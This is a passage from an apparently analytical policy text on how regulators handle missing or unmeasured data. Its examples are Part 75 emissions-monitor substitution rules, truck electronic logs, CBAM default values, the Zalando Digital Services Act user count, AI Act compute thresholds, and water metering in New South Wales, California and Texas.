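Monitors sometimes fail or need to be taken out of service for maintenance, and even a running monitor's readings do not count after a failed or overdue test. If a plant could leave these hours blank or fill them with a typical value, a manager who expected high emissions would have a reason to switch the monitor off. Part 75 therefore has a missing-data rule, which sets the number a plant must enter for hours without usable data.

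The number depends on how long the gap lasts and on the monitor's availability. The eCFR's *Determination of monitor data availability for standard missing data procedures* defines availability as the share of the unit's last 8,760 operating hours with valid readings. Those hours span one year for a unit that never stops and longer, up to three years, for a unit that runs less often.

For sulphur dioxide, *Standard missing data procedures for SO2, NOX, and flow rate*, also in the eCFR, sets these values:

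| Availability | Length of gap | Concentration to enter for each missing hour |
|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | Up to 24 hours | Average of the hour before and the hour after |
| 95% or more | Over 24 hours | That average or the 90th percentile of recent readings, whichever is higher |
| 90% to under 95% | Up to 8 hours | Average of the hour before and the hour after |
| 90% to under 95% | Over 8 hours | That average or the 95th percentile of recent readings, whichever is higher |
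| 80% to under 90% | Any | Highest recent reading |
| Under 80% | Any | Highest concentration the unit could produce |

"Recent" means the last 720 hours with valid readings (30 days of continuous running). The 90th percentile is the level that a tenth of those readings exceed.

In a hypothetical example, the sulphur dioxide analysers at two identical units fail for 12 hours. At each unit the reading was 400 parts per million in the hour before the failure and 420 in the hour after. The 90th percentile of recent readings is 520, and the 95th is 560. The flow monitors keep working and show a steady 50 million cubic feet an hour.

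The first unit has an availability of 97 percent. Its gap is shorter than 24 hours, so the unit uses the average of 400 and 420, which is 410. Using the formula above, it reports 20.4 tons for the 12 hours.

The second unit has an availability of 92 percent, so its gap is over the 8-hour limit. Its operator must enter a concentration of 560 and report 27.9 tons. The extra 7.5 tons would have cost about $2,200 in allowances at the 2004 price of $300 each. If availability had been below 80 percent and the highest concentration the unit could produce was 1,000, the operator would have had to report 49.8 tons.

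Even a unit with a good record must use the higher value for the whole gap once the gap exceeds the limit. If the first unit's analyser were out for 24 hours, the unit would report 40.8 tons, but a 25th hour would raise the total to 54.0. That hour adds about 13 tons, compared with about 1.7 for an ordinary hour, so the plant has a strong reason to finish the repair within a day.

A long gap also lowers availability, which the computer recalculates every hour. Nine more missing hours can take a unit from 95.1 percent to below 95, where the rules are stricter. An operator can avoid these consequences with a certified backup monitor, because its readings count as if they came from the main one under eCFR's *General provisions*.

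The rules for nitrogen oxides and gas flow use the same availability levels and time limits, but the lookback period is 2,160 hours and includes only hours when the unit was producing a similar amount of power. If the sulphur dioxide analyser and the flow monitor fail at the same time, the plant has to multiply one substitute value by the other, so the overestimates compound.

A plant with a good record can fill a gap of a few hours with the average of the hours on either side, so it might try to hide high emissions by switching off its monitor until they fell. The most likely cause of a sudden rise is a breakdown of the scrubber, the equipment that removes sulphur dioxide from the gas. The rule therefore requires plants with scrubbers to show from operating records that the equipment was working during the gap. Without those records, the plant must enter the highest concentration it could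 produce. A plant with no scrubber can hide less in a few hours, because its emissions depend mostly on the sulphur in the coal.

### How often plants need substitute values

EPA (2021) examined about 181 million hourly values that 3,963 units submitted for 2015 to 2019. Only 0.6 percent were substitutes. The share ranged from 0.2 percent for oxygen, which plants measure to help calculate other quantities, to 1.1 percent for gas flow. For sulphur dioxide it was 0.9 percent.

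The agency sorted the substitute values into three tiers by how likely they were to overstate emissions. The tier most likely to overstate them made up 0.5 percent of the data or less for every quantity, but it was the largest of the three, with 468,781 values, or 42 percent of all substitutes. Most monitors were very reliable, but when data went missing, plants often had to enter a value that was probably much too high. Anyone using the data to study a particular plant would do well to check which hours were measured.

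It is hard to say how much of this reliability the missing-data rule produced, because no similar plants operated without one. Allowance prices give some reason to doubt the rule's importance. After 2012, sulphur dioxide allowances in the Acid Rain Program sold for less than a dollar at the EPA's yearly auctions, because stricter rules and cheap natural gas had cut emissions far below the cap. At that price, the second unit's 7.5 extra tons would have cost it only a few dollars, yet plants kept their monitors running. Many also belonged to newer trading programmes with more expensive allowances, and all still had a legal duty to monitor. By then the companies also had two decades of practice and staff whose job was to maintain the equipment.

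### Costs, and why the design was feasible

*Markets for Clean Air* (Ellerman, Joskow and colleagues, 2000), an economic study of the programme's early years, estimated that monitoring cost somewhat over $100,000 a year per unit, roughly 7 percent of what companies spent on complying with the sulphur dioxide limits. A big coal unit could release tens of thousands of tons a year, so monitoring cost only a few dollars per ton emitted. The same system on a small factory's boiler that released 20 tons a year would cost over $5,000 per ton.

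The programme could require expensive instruments because it regulated a few thousand large units, and nearly all of each unit's sulphur dioxide left through one chimney. The EPA also kept costs down by exempting small sources from the full requirements. Its simplest method is open to units that burn oil or gas and release no more than 25 tons of sulphur dioxide and less than 100 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. The units that could qualify together accounted for under 1 percent of emissions.

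Analysers for sulphur dioxide were in use before the programme began, but flow monitors were uncommon, and nobody was sure how accurate they could be. After field tests, the EPA allowed an error of 15 percent until the end of 1999 and 10 percent after that. Many companies and others who commented on the draft rule thought the 10 percent limit was impossible. In 2000 the average error was 3.3 percent. A regulator may therefore be able to require an instrument that is not quite good enough yet, if it tests the technology first and gives manufacturers several years to improve it.

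Allowances made enforcement much simpler. Every ton had a price, so overestimating emissions cost money without any court case. The penalty for holding too few allowances was also automatic. In 2004 it was $2,963 a ton, about ten times the price of an allowance. That year, four of 3,391 units were short a total of 465 tons, and their owners paid about $1.4 million in penalties. Buying the missing allowances would have cost about $139,500.

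Burtraw (1996), an economist who reviewed the first year, found almost complete compliance without enforcement action and credited the penalty system. Schakenbach and colleagues put compliance above 99 percent over the programme's first decade and attribute much of this to the monitoring rules. They helped run the programme, so they are not neutral. They also could not separate the effect of monitoring from that of cheap allowances, which made it easy to comply. But compliance was far better than Giles estimates for most environmental rules.

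### Electronic logs in trucks

The chimney monitors record the gas that the law limits, but other compulsory instruments record something that regulators hope is closely related to the harm. For example, American truck drivers may drive for at most 11 hours within a 14-hour working day, a limit meant to prevent crashes caused by fatigue. Drivers used to record their hours in paper logs, which were easy to falsify. Since 18 December 2017, most have had to use an electronic logging device, which connects to the engine and automatically records when the truck is moving.

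The government had good reason to expect electronic logs to reduce crashes. The Congressional Research Service's *The Hours of Service (HOS) Rule for Commercial Truck Drivers* (2020) cites an estimate that up to 20 percent of bus and large-truck crashes involve a tired driver. In an earlier government study, reported in the trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking, trucks with electronic logs had 11.7 percent fewer crashes per mile and 53 percent fewer violations of the driving limits. But the study covered only 11 carriers, mostly large ones, which had chosen to install the devices and may have been more careful in other ways. In 2015 the Department of Transportation forecast that a mandate would prevent 1,844 crashes and 26 deaths a year.

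Alex Scott, Andrew Balthrop and Jason Miller tested these expectations in *Unintended Responses to IT-Enabled Monitoring*, using records of millions of roadside inspections and federal crash data from before and after the mandate. Most large carriers already had electronic logs, so the mandate changed little for them. The researchers therefore used them as a comparison group for small carriers, most of which had to switch from paper logs. Balthrop's university summarised the study in *New Research Questions Benefits of Federally Mandated Truck Monitoring Devices*.

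The devices clearly improved compliance with the limits on hours. *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?*, an article for MHL News, reports that the most serious violations fell by about 36 percent soon after the mandate began, and that the fall reached more than 50 percent after strict enforcement started in April 2018. The true improvement may have been larger, since inspectors must have missed some violations that drivers had hidden in their paper logs.

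An early version of the study, which used data up to September 2018, found no decrease in crashes among small carriers, FreightWaves reported in *Research reveals mixed ELD safety effects*. The later version found that crashes rose 11.6 percent for owner-operators, who typically drive their own single truck, and 9 percent for carriers with two to 20 trucks, according to Heavy Duty Trucking. Balthrop told the magazine that unsafe driving, such as speeding or following too closely, had risen by about a third among carriers that adopted the devices.

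The researchers attribute this to drivers hurrying. Companies pay many drivers by the mile, so a strict limit on hours reduces their income unless they drive faster. A driver who took 12 hours for a 660-mile trip and falsified the log could average 55 miles an hour, but finishing within 11 hours requires an average of 60. The device records the driving time correctly in both cases, but it does not record how tired the driver is or change how the driver is paid.

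Some critics replied that the researchers should have counted only crashes caused by fatigue, since the limit was meant to prevent those. That count would help explain what happened and might well show an improvement, but it would be a poor test of the mandate as a whole. If fatigue plays a part in 20 percent of crashes and better compliance prevents a quarter of those, total crashes fall by 5 percent. A 9 percent increase from other causes would more than cancel the gain.

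The evidence on speeding is less settled. An industry analyst quoted in CCJ's *An alternative take on speeding violation rates under the ELD mandate* had seen speeding violations decrease, though he did not dispute the finding on crashes. He thought drivers were slowing down because many carriers buy the logging device as part of a larger system that also shows managers how fast each truck is going. Both accounts could be true of different carriers, because an owner-operator has no manager watching.

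After about five years, FreightWaves saw no sign of the improvement that the government had forecast. Deaths in crashes involving large trucks rose from about 4,900 in 2017 to about 5,800 in 2021, according to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. But all deaths on American roads rose by about 15 percent over the same period, partly because people drove more recklessly during the pandemic, so the national totals cannot show the devices' effect. The comparison between small and large carriers is better evidence, although it covers less than a year of the mandate, when many drivers were still getting used to it.

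## Default values and presumptions for firms that do not measure

The missing-data rule penalises power plants for gaps in readings from monitors they already own. Regulators can put similar pressure on a firm that has no instrument by assigning it a default value, which applies until the firm supplies an acceptable measurement. The firm does not have to buy an instrument, so this works only if measuring saves it money.

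### When measuring pays

Suppose a government charges t for each tonne of pollution. A firm truly releases e tonnes, the default is d tonnes, and measuring costs k, including verification. The firm pays td if it accepts the default and te + k if it measures, so it measures only if

t(d − e) > k

Suppose the charge is €50 a tonne, the default is 10,000 tonnes and measuring costs €60,000 a year. A factory that releases 8,000 tonnes can cut its bill from €500,000 to €400,000 by measuring, a net gain of €40,000. A factory that releases 9,000 tonnes would save only €50,000, so it accepts the default. The break-even point is 8,800 tonnes. Factories that release more than that do not measure, so one that releases 20,000 tonnes pays half of what it should.

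The formula leaves out the value of repairs, which lower a factory's bill only if it measures. Suppose the 9,000-tonne factory could eliminate 1,000 tonnes by spending €30,000 on a repair. If it measured, the repair would save €50,000 in charges, a net gain of €20,000. Adding this to the original €50,000 brings the benefit of measuring to €70,000, which is now more than measuring costs.

The formula also assumes that the firm roughly knows its emissions before it measures them. A manager may have to guess, or pay for a short trial. If the law lets the firm see the result before deciding whether to submit it, a bad result won't raise its pollution bill, and the firm risks only the cost of the trial. But the result stays in the firm's files, and Wagner pointed out that an opponent in a lawsuit can demand it.

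### How voluntary measurement can spread

*Regulating pollution with endogenous monitoring* (Millock, Sunding and Zilberman, 2002) proposed taxing polluters differently depending on whether they had installed a monitoring device. *Adverse Selection as a Policy Instrument* (Cicala, Hémous and Olsen, 2023) studied a version in which the default value for firms that do not measure rises as cleaner firms stop using it.

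Suppose four firms release 1, 2, 3 and 4 tonnes, measuring is free, and the default is the average release of the firms that have not yet measured. The default starts at 2.5 tonnes, so the firms that release 1 and 2 tonnes measure. It then rises to 3.5 tonnes, so the firm that releases 3 tonnes measures next. This leaves the last firm with a default of 4 tonnes, which is its true value even though it has not measured.

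The regulator needs to know the total released, but not how much each firm releases. For example, if the total is 10 tonnes and two firms measure their releases at 1 and 2 tonnes, the regulator divides the remaining 7 tonnes between the two firms that did not measure. For methane, aircraft surveys could supply the total.

If measuring costs money, the process can stop early. Suppose measuring costs each firm as much as the charge on 0.6 tonnes. At first, only the 1-tonne firm gains by measuring. The default rises to 3 tonnes, so the 2-tonne firm measures too. The default then rises to 3.5 tonnes, but the 3-tonne firm would save the charge on only half a tonne, so it does not measure. The two dirtiest firms each pay for 3.5 tonnes.

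Some of this measurement may be wasteful. When the 1-tonne firm measures, its bill falls by the charge on 1.5 tonnes, and the higher default raises the other firms' combined bills by the same amount. If no firm changes its output or repairs anything, the money spent on the instrument brings society no benefit. Cicala and colleagues therefore conclude that the ideal policy would include a certification fee to discourage firms from measuring merely to shift the tax onto others.

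They estimated the benefits for oil and gas wells drilled in 2019 in the Permian Basin of Texas and New Mexico, valuing the harm from methane at $1,500 a tonne. A tax on output, set to match the average harm, would reduce the wells' methane emissions by only about 4 percent, because the tax per barrel would be the same however much a well leaked. A tax on each well's own methane would reduce emissions by about 80 percent in the main calculation, and by just over half in an alternative with more detailed assumptions. In both calculations, the net benefit was about $1.2 billion before measurement costs, although the statistical uncertainty was large.

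According to Cicala and colleagues, voluntary measurement could achieve nearly all of this because most wells leak much less than the average. They expected about 65 percent of sites to measure in the first round, and another 20 percent after the first increase in the default. The first round would achieve little by itself, since the sites that measured would already be fairly clean and the others would still pay the old rate.

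The gain came to about $425,000 per site. The researchers thought measurement would cost at most about $100,000, allowing for monthly visits over eight years and $40,000 of equipment. That estimate may be too low, because an inspector who visits once a month can easily miss a tank hatch left open the next day. But even four times that cost would be less than the gain. The paper's 2026 revision still finds significant benefits for methane.

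### The EU's carbon border charge

Factories in the European Union must hold allowances for the carbon dioxide they release. Since January 2026, the EU has also charged importers for the emissions from making certain goods abroad, including steel, aluminium, cement and fertiliser, under its carbon border adjustment mechanism (CBAM). The 2023 regulation behind the charge lets an importer declare either the actual emissions of the factory that made the goods or a default value, as the European Commission (2025) notes in its rules on free allowances. Cicala and colleagues say this design closely resembles their own.

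An importer that uses a default multiplies it by the tonnes imported and by the price of an EU allowance, as the law firm O'Melveny explains. The importer can subtract an amount for the free allowances that EU factories still receive.

The European Commission's Implementing Regulation 2025/2621 sets the defaults by product and country and adds a mark-up. For most goods the mark-up is 10 percent in 2026, 20 percent in 2027 and 30 percent from 2028, with a lower rate for fertilisers. The mark-up accounts for factories that pollute more than their country's average. The Commission lacked good data on how much emissions vary among foreign factories, so it used the variation among EU factories.

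The mark-up can change which factories gain by measuring. Suppose the default for a type of steel is 2.0 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel and an allowance costs €80. Plant A actually releases 1.8 tonnes and plant B 2.5. Ignoring the adjustment for free allowances and the cost of measuring, an importer would save these amounts by declaring actual emissions:

| Year | Default with mark-up | Saving per tonne of steel, plant A | Saving per tonne of steel, plant B |
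|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 2.2 | €32 | −€24 |
| 2027 | 2.4 | €48 | −€8 |
| 2028 | 2.6 | €64 | €8 |

Plant B does better on the default value until 2028. Even then, if measuring costs €20,000 a year, it has to export 2,500 tonnes that year for the saving to cover the cost. Plant A has to export 625 tonnes in 2026 and about 313 in 2028.

A manufacturer that uses materials from several countries might say that it does not know the origin of steel that came from a country with a high default. In that case, the regulation requires the importer to use the value for the country with the highest emissions for that material.

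It is too early to tell how many importers will prefer actual data to default values. Verifiers cannot finish checking a factory's 2026 emissions until the year is over, according to the steel distributors' association EUROMETAL (*Provisional CBAM calculation values pass committee vote*). Importers cannot buy certificates for their 2026 imports until 1 February 2027 (Silva 2026, *European Commission outlines CBAM certificate purchase and surrender timetable*). The Commission expected many importers to rely on defaults at first, partly because there might be too few verifiers.

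The charge will probably cover 417 more products, made largely of steel and aluminium, from 2028. Negotiators for the Council and the European Parliament agreed on 1 December 2026 to add them, EUbusiness reported in *EU strikes deal to revise EU's carbon border adjustment mechanism* (2026). Both institutions still have to adopt the deal formally.

### Zalando and the users it could not separate

A default can also decide whether a law applies to a firm. The EU's Digital Services Act imposes extra duties on online platforms with an average of at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Zalando, a German fashion retailer, sells its own stock and lets other companies sell through its website. Only people exposed to those other companies' listings count towards the threshold.

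Zalando had about 83 million monthly users. It used the share of sales value that came from other companies to estimate that about 31 million of those users counted. The European Commission counted all 83 million and designated Zalando a very large platform in April 2023.

In September 2025, the EU's General Court rejected Zalando's challenge to the decision (*Zalando v Commission*, case T-348/23). It held that the Commission could count all of Zalando's users, because Zalando could not separate those who had seen other sellers' listings from those who had not. Zalando said it would appeal.

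The court had good reason to distrust the estimate, because other sellers' share of sales can be lower than the share of people who see their listings. If each of 100 customers spends €63 on a shop's own clothes and €37 on other sellers', the other sellers have 37 percent of sales, but all 100 customers have seen their listings. People who look at a listing without buying anything also count.

The Digital Services Act does not require platforms to track individual users, so Zalando had no duty to collect the missing data. A platform in the same position now has a strong reason to collect it if it believes its true count is below 45 million, but gains nothing if it expects a count of 60 million, since it would face the same duties either way. The Commission's figure was also the highest possible count, so no platform could use it to hide a larger one. But some platforms below the threshold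 may have to choose between taking on duties that were not meant for them and tracking their customers more closely.

### AI models that another firm has modified

Many businesses take an existing AI model and train it further. The EU's AI Act does not specify when such a business becomes responsible for the new model as its provider. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) suggest that a business generally becomes the provider if its modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

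Developers often keep the original figure secret. If the business cannot reasonably be expected to know it and cannot estimate it, the guidelines substitute a third of a legal threshold. For a model with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the most capable models, that is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. For other general-purpose models it is a third of 10²³ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²².

Suppose the original developer used 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train a model and a software company uses another 5 × 10²⁴ to modify it. If the company knows the original figure, its limit is a third of that figure, or 2 × 10²⁵, and it is well below the limit. Otherwise, the substitute limit of 3.3 × 10²⁴ applies, and the company exceeds it and takes on the duties that the Act imposes on developers of models above 10²⁵ FLOP.

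The substitute is usually stricter than the true limit, because most models with systemic risk took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train. This gives the software company a reason to find out the original model's figure, but the developer of that model has it and loses nothing by keeping it secret. The company can ask for the figure in a contract, though a small customer has little power to insist. The guidelines are not binding, and in 2025 the Commission expected few modifications to reach the limit.

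The Act also presumes that a model above its threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP has high-impact capabilities. The developer can try to rebut this with evidence such as benchmark scores. Its duties continue while the Commission considers the evidence, so it cannot delay them with a weak argument.

### Defaults that are too low or too high

In the example of four firms, a fixed default of 2.5 tonnes would make the government's total less accurate. The two cleanest firms would measure and pay for 1 and 2 tonnes, while the 3-tonne and 4-tonne firms would pay for 2.5 each. The government would charge for 8 tonnes, although it charged for the correct total of 10 before anyone measured. A 30 percent mark-up would raise the default to 3.25 tonnes and lead the 3-tonne firm to measure, but the total would still be 9.25. The mark-up would have to reach 60 percent before the 4-tonne firm stopped gaining from the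 default.

Regulators can reduce this problem by raising the default as clean firms stop using it, or by starting well above the average. The EU has sometimes taken the second approach. According to EUROMETAL's *Draft CBAM default values act clarifies revision logic*, the Commission used the 90th percentile of reported values for a product and country only where it had more than 30 values, this raised the default, and the country had more than 3 percent of the import market. Cicala and colleagues also suggest sending inspectors mainly to firms that have not measured, which gives the dirtiest ones another reason to measure.

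High default values are hard on small suppliers. In *A guide to the EU CBAM*, written for the climate group Sandbag, Neder (2026) calculates that Chinese producers of flat steel may be better off using default values if they export less than 550 tonnes a year to the EU. The break-even point falls to 350 tonnes by 2034. A clean producer below that level pays for emissions it did not release, because proving its actual emissions would cost even more.

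One reply is that a €20,000 measurement is not worth making to correct a €10,000 error, which is reasonable economics but does little to help the supplier. A more useful response is to make verification cheaper. Neder reports that firms already accredited to check emissions in the EU will get fast-track approval, and that they can use Chinese organisations for site visits. The gradual mark-up also gives suppliers time, though it protects dirty factories that could afford to measure as well as small ones that could not.

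Companies also have a reason to lobby over the default values. EUROMETAL reports that European steelmakers thought the draft values were too low, particularly for China, while importers thought they were too high, particularly for Indonesia. Using the 90th percentile seemed to favour the steelmakers. High defaults make foreign steel more expensive, which helps European steelmakers whether or not the figures are accurate.

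Cicala and colleagues argue that clean firms will support measurement because it lowers their tax, so opposition will shrink to a small group of dirty firms as the default rises. This seems plausible for wells in one oilfield, but less so for the EU's border charge, because European steelmakers also gain when clean foreign competitors cannot afford to measure. A fixed formula that updated the defaults from verified data would leave less room for lobbying, but the EU instead plans to review its defaults and mark-ups by December 2027.

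Defaults can also contain mistakes. In July 2026, the Commission's Implementing Regulation 2026/1740 corrected transcription errors in the published tables and applied the corrections retroactively. Missing entries for several countries, including Zambia and Zimbabwe, had left importers with general values at least as high as the correct ones.

Even accurate measurement may do little for the climate if a producer can choose which goods to send to the EU. Neder estimates that the charge on Chinese exports would be about €1.4 billion a year once it takes full effect in 2034, assuming average emissions. If China sent its cleanest products to the EU, the charge would fall to about €300 million. China's total emissions might not fall, because its dirtier plants could supply other customers. China could do this fairly easily with flat steel, because the exports covered by the charge are only 0.8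 percent of its production.

Cicala and colleagues call this rearrangement of buyers and sellers reshuffling. They also describe a related problem, backfilling, in which dirtier, uncertified producers expand to supply customers outside the countries that impose the charge. In a model of steel trade between Brazil and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, they found that a well-designed certification scheme could achieve nearly three-quarters of the benefit of a global carbon tax, but only if the importing countries limited who could certify. If every Brazilian producer could choose certification, the result was slightly worse than an ordinary border charge based on average emissions.

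### Why incident counts have no obvious default

A regulator would find it much harder to choose a default for the number of incidents involving an AI system than for emissions from steelmaking. It can calculate an average for steel because factories that use similar processes release fairly similar emissions per tonne. Nobody has a comparable figure for AI incidents per million conversations, and the rate would depend on the model, what people used it for and what counted as an incident. There is also no outside survey of total incidents, so the regulator could not subtract those counted by companies that measure and calculate an average for the rest.

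A low count is also poor evidence that few incidents occurred. Suppose a regulator assigned 100 incidents a year to any company without its own count. A company could search carelessly, find 5, and report that instead. A competitor that searched thoroughly and found 80 would look sixteen times worse, even if its product was safer. A default of zero would be no better, because a company could keep it by not searching at all.

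The regulator could instead base the penalty on how well a company looks for incidents. For example, it could impose stricter duties on a company that cannot show that it keeps adequate logs and investigates complaints. The company would then have a reason to look, and the regulator would not have to guess how many incidents there were.

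## Water use: meters on farms and surveys of data centres

A water meter is much cheaper and simpler than a chimney monitor, but governments have had more trouble getting meters onto farm pumps than monitors onto power plants. Most of the few thousand units in the Acid Rain Program had working monitors within five years of the law passing. The Australian state of New South Wales made meters compulsory on tens of thousands of pumps in 2018, and installation was still far from complete in 2026.

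### Compulsory meters in New South Wales

In 2017, television reporters alleged that some irrigators were taking river water illegally. Ken Matthews, a former senior public servant, investigated for the New South Wales government and recommended the principle of "no meter, no pump". The government set out to put accurate meters on about 95 percent of the state's capacity to take licensed water, according to the NSW Department of Planning and Environment's *Review of the non-urban metering framework* (2023). It left out the smallest pumps because metering them could cost more than it was worth.

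A new meter must have a design approved under a national standard, AS4747. Once installed, it should read within 5 percent of the true volume, so if a farm pumps 500 megalitres (ML), or 500 million litres, its meter could record anything from 475 to 525 ML. The farmer hires a certified installer, who checks the meter and fits seals that show any tampering. On larger pumps, a data logger sends the readings to a government database. If the connection fails for 72 hours or more, the farmer must notify WaterNSW, the state's bulk water supplier.

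The requirements depend on the size of the pump and on the entitlement, which is the volume that the attached licences allow the owner to take in a year. NSW DCCEEW's *Metering rule amendments in the Water Management (General) Regulation 2018* (2025), a fact sheet from the department now in charge of water, gives these thresholds:

| Pump or bore | Equipment | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| River pump 500 mm or more in diameter | Approved meter, certified installation, data logger and transmitter | Already passed |
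| Entitlement of 100 ML or more | The same | Inland: already passed. Coast: 1 December 2026 |
| Entitlement over 15 ML and under 100 ML | Approved meter; the rest is optional | 1 December 2027, or renewal of the owner's approval if later |
| Entitlement of 15 ML or less | None, unless the owner trades water | None |

Bores under 200 mm in diameter and river pumps under 100 mm are generally exempt from metering. Licensed users must report how much they take even if they have no meter, so the state still depends on estimates for the smallest farms.

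The government has repeatedly postponed the deadlines. It moved the deadline for owners of the largest pumps from December 2019 to December 2020, and the one for coastal farms from December 2022 to December 2026. After the extended deadline for the largest pumps, inspectors found that 45 percent of them still had no accurate meter, according to Utility Magazine's *Regulator takes action at pumps without accurate meters*.

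By October 2023, over 70 percent of the working pumps in that first group complied fully. The rate was 38 percent in the southern inland region and 25 percent in the northern inland region, where the deadline had passed 21 months earlier.

NSW DCCEEW's *Non-urban metering review implementation quarterly report* (2026) uses a different measure, the share of licensed entitlement that meets the metering rules. This share was 70 percent in March 2026, up from 66.9 percent in September 2025 (NSW DCCEEW 2025). The goal was 95 percent by 1 December 2026, but at that pace the state would have reached about 74 percent.

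### Counting pumps that may not exist

The 70 percent covers only pumps that the department assumes are in use. Counting every pump on the register lowers the figure to 37 percent.

The register is unreliable because it includes pumps that owners never built or no longer use. The Natural Resources Access Regulator (NRAR), which enforces the rules, describes the problem in its *Metering compliance reports*. Its inspectors visited more than half of the roughly 1,080 pumps in the first group and found that many were below the size limit or could not take water. Of the pumps that were 500 mm or larger, over 90 percent had accurate meters. The two inland groups each have almost ten times as many pumps, too many for inspectors to visit, so NRAR uses licence records and maps to identify inactive ones. It acknowledges that this method is less accurate.

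NSW DCCEEW reported a compliance rate of 45 percent for all pumps in December 2025. By March 2026 that rate had fallen to 37 percent, while the rate for active pumps stayed at 70 percent. Farmers are unlikely to have removed that many meters in three months, so the records probably changed. The state is now asking owners to classify each pump as working, unbuilt or out of use. This should make the figures more accurate, but it could also raise the compliance rate without anyone installing a meter.

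### Reasons for the delay

The main obstacle was a shortage of certified installers, according to NSW DCCEEW's *Recommendations report* (2024). The pandemic also delayed deliveries of equipment, and floods destroyed meters and cut off farms. Some farmers already had systems for transmitting data, but the government rejected them for not meeting its data and security requirements. Small farmers complained about the cost. The department accepted these obstacles were genuine but wrote that other water users had made no real attempt to comply. It estimated that the state could need another 15 years to meter most of its licensed water.

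About 9,000 pumps with entitlements of 100 ML or more still lacked compliant meters at that time. About 16,000 others belonged to small or low-risk users and accounted for less than 5 percent of entitlement, but their owners were competing for the same installers. The state therefore relaxed the rules for small pumps in 2025. It also let plumbers and electricians qualify as installers through a short course, which 123 people had completed by March 2026.

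The government also reduced checks on existing meters. Installers used to recheck each meter after five years. The first recheck now comes after ten, whereas power plants check their monitors every day. A meter that starts to read low in its second year could therefore stay wrong for eight more years unless somebody notices odd readings.

NRAR's *Metering regulations* (2026) lists penalties that include fines, interruptions to the farm's water supply and, in extreme cases, prosecution. In the first three months of 2026, the regulator sent advisory letters about 256 large inland pumps and took enforcement action, which includes formal warnings, for 29. A harsher policy would have punished some owners who could not find an installer, although this one seems lenient towards farms that are years late.

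Much of New South Wales lies in the Murray–Darling Basin, a river system shared with neighbouring states. The Inspector-General of Water Compliance's *Murray-Darling Basin Metering Report Card* (2025) notes that a 2018 agreement commits the basin's governments to having metering rules but sets no date for finishing the work. South Australia is the only state in the basin where every meter either meets the new standard or is an approved older model.

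Floodwater is harder to measure than water from a pump. After heavy rain, some farms capture water as it spreads across the land and store it in large reservoirs. By June 2024, New South Wales had licensed 76 percent of this water but had only 122 meters for 513 licensed reservoirs, although one meter can serve several. The state calculated the volume with models. In Queensland, meters recorded 13 percent of the floodwater that farms captured.

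### California's broader definition of measurement

California passed its measurement law, Senate Bill 88, in 2015 during a severe drought. The regulation that followed applies to anyone with a right to divert more than 10 acre-feet (about 12 ML) a year from a river or stream. They must measure the rate and volume they divert and send the data to the state, according to the State Water Board's *NOTICE of Document Availability* (2025). The largest diverters had to start in January 2017 and record their flow every hour. The smallest had another year to start and could record it weekly.

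Water News Network's *Diverters Reminded to Measure Water Use Under Law* notes that state officials reported a lack of compliance. Small farms often could not afford the equipment. Some avoided the rule by giving up their water right or reducing its size, according to Ag Alert (2022), the California Farm Bureau's newspaper. Factories similarly escaped toxic-release reporting by using slightly less of a chemical. But a farmer who gives up or reduces a water right also loses permission to take that water.

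The State Water Board adopted a revised regulation in August 2025 (ACWA's *State Water Board Adopts Revised Water Measurement and Reporting Regulations* (2025)). The board treats anything as a "measuring device" if it records a quantity, such as electricity consumption, from which the farmer can calculate the volume of water. In the terms used here, that calculated volume is an estimate.

A pump that is 70 percent efficient and lifts water 50 metres needs about 0.195 kilowatt-hours for each cubic metre. If it uses 10,000 kilowatt-hours, it has moved about 51,400 cubic metres. If wear reduces its efficiency to 60 percent, the same electricity moves only 44,000, but a farmer who keeps using the old conversion still reports 51,400. Estimating water use from electricity costs much less than a new meter, but someone has to retest the pump regularly.

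### Estimating water use from satellites

Scientists can use satellite images to estimate a farm's water use without any equipment on the farm. The images do not record pumping, so scientists use them to calculate evapotranspiration, which is the water that evaporates from soil and passes into the air through plants.

Many of the methods begin with the energy that a field absorbs from the sun. Some of this energy warms the ground, some warms the air, and the rest evaporates water. Evaporation cools the leaves, so a well-watered crop is cooler than a dry one. The satellite records surface temperature and plant cover. Scientists combine these with weather data to calculate how much energy went into evaporation, and therefore how much water evaporated.

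OpenET, a public system covering the mainland United States, combines six such models and gives results for squares 30 metres wide. Researchers compared it with 152 ground stations, most of which recorded water vapour rising from the land. On cropland, OpenET's monthly figures were wrong by an average of 15.8 millimetres, or 17 percent of the water that evaporated, and were on average 6 percent too low.

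Converting evaporation into an estimate of pumping takes two more steps. Suppose a 50-hectare field lost 800 millimetres of water to evaporation in a season and rain supplied 200 of them. Irrigation supplied the other 600, or 300 ML over the whole field. If a fifth of the pumped water ran off or sank below the roots, the farm pumped 375 ML.

Each step can add error. If the satellite estimate is 10 percent too high, the calculated pumping rises by 13 percent to 425 ML, because the amount of rain subtracted stays the same. If a tenth of the water is lost instead of a fifth, the farm actually pumped 333 ML.

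Another group of researchers tested such calculations against farmers' records and flow meters in a heavily irrigated part of the United States. Over whole growing seasons, the bias was only 1.6 to 4.9 percent. But the calculations explained 53 to 74 percent of the variation among fields, and they matched the records better over several years than in a single year. The method is therefore much better suited to estimating a region's total water use than to billing a single farm.

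A satellite estimate can still help an inspector decide which farms to visit. If a meter shows 340 ML and the satellite estimate is 375 ML, the difference means little. If the meter shows 150 ML, it may be broken, or the farm may have another source of water. *Toward Sustainable Groundwater Management* (2024) proposes using OpenET to check meters and to estimate pumping on farms without them, which include most irrigated farms in the western United States. A 2022 bill in California would have let farmers report diversions using evapotranspiration, but Ag Alert reported that the Farm Bureau was worried about the rates the state would apply.

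### The Texas surveys

Satellite estimates do not work for data centres, the large buildings full of computers that run AI models and other online services. The computers turn electricity into heat, and many sites use water to remove it. Texas has written to the operators to try to find out how much water they use.

The Texas Water Development Board plans the state's water supply and sends large users a compulsory survey every year. According to *Texas asked data centers to report their water use* (Hunt, 2026), the board surveyed only one data centre in 2020, which replied. The number surveyed rose from 22 in 2023 to 341 in 2025. The Texas Tribune reported that a third replied in 2024 and 17 percent in 2025.

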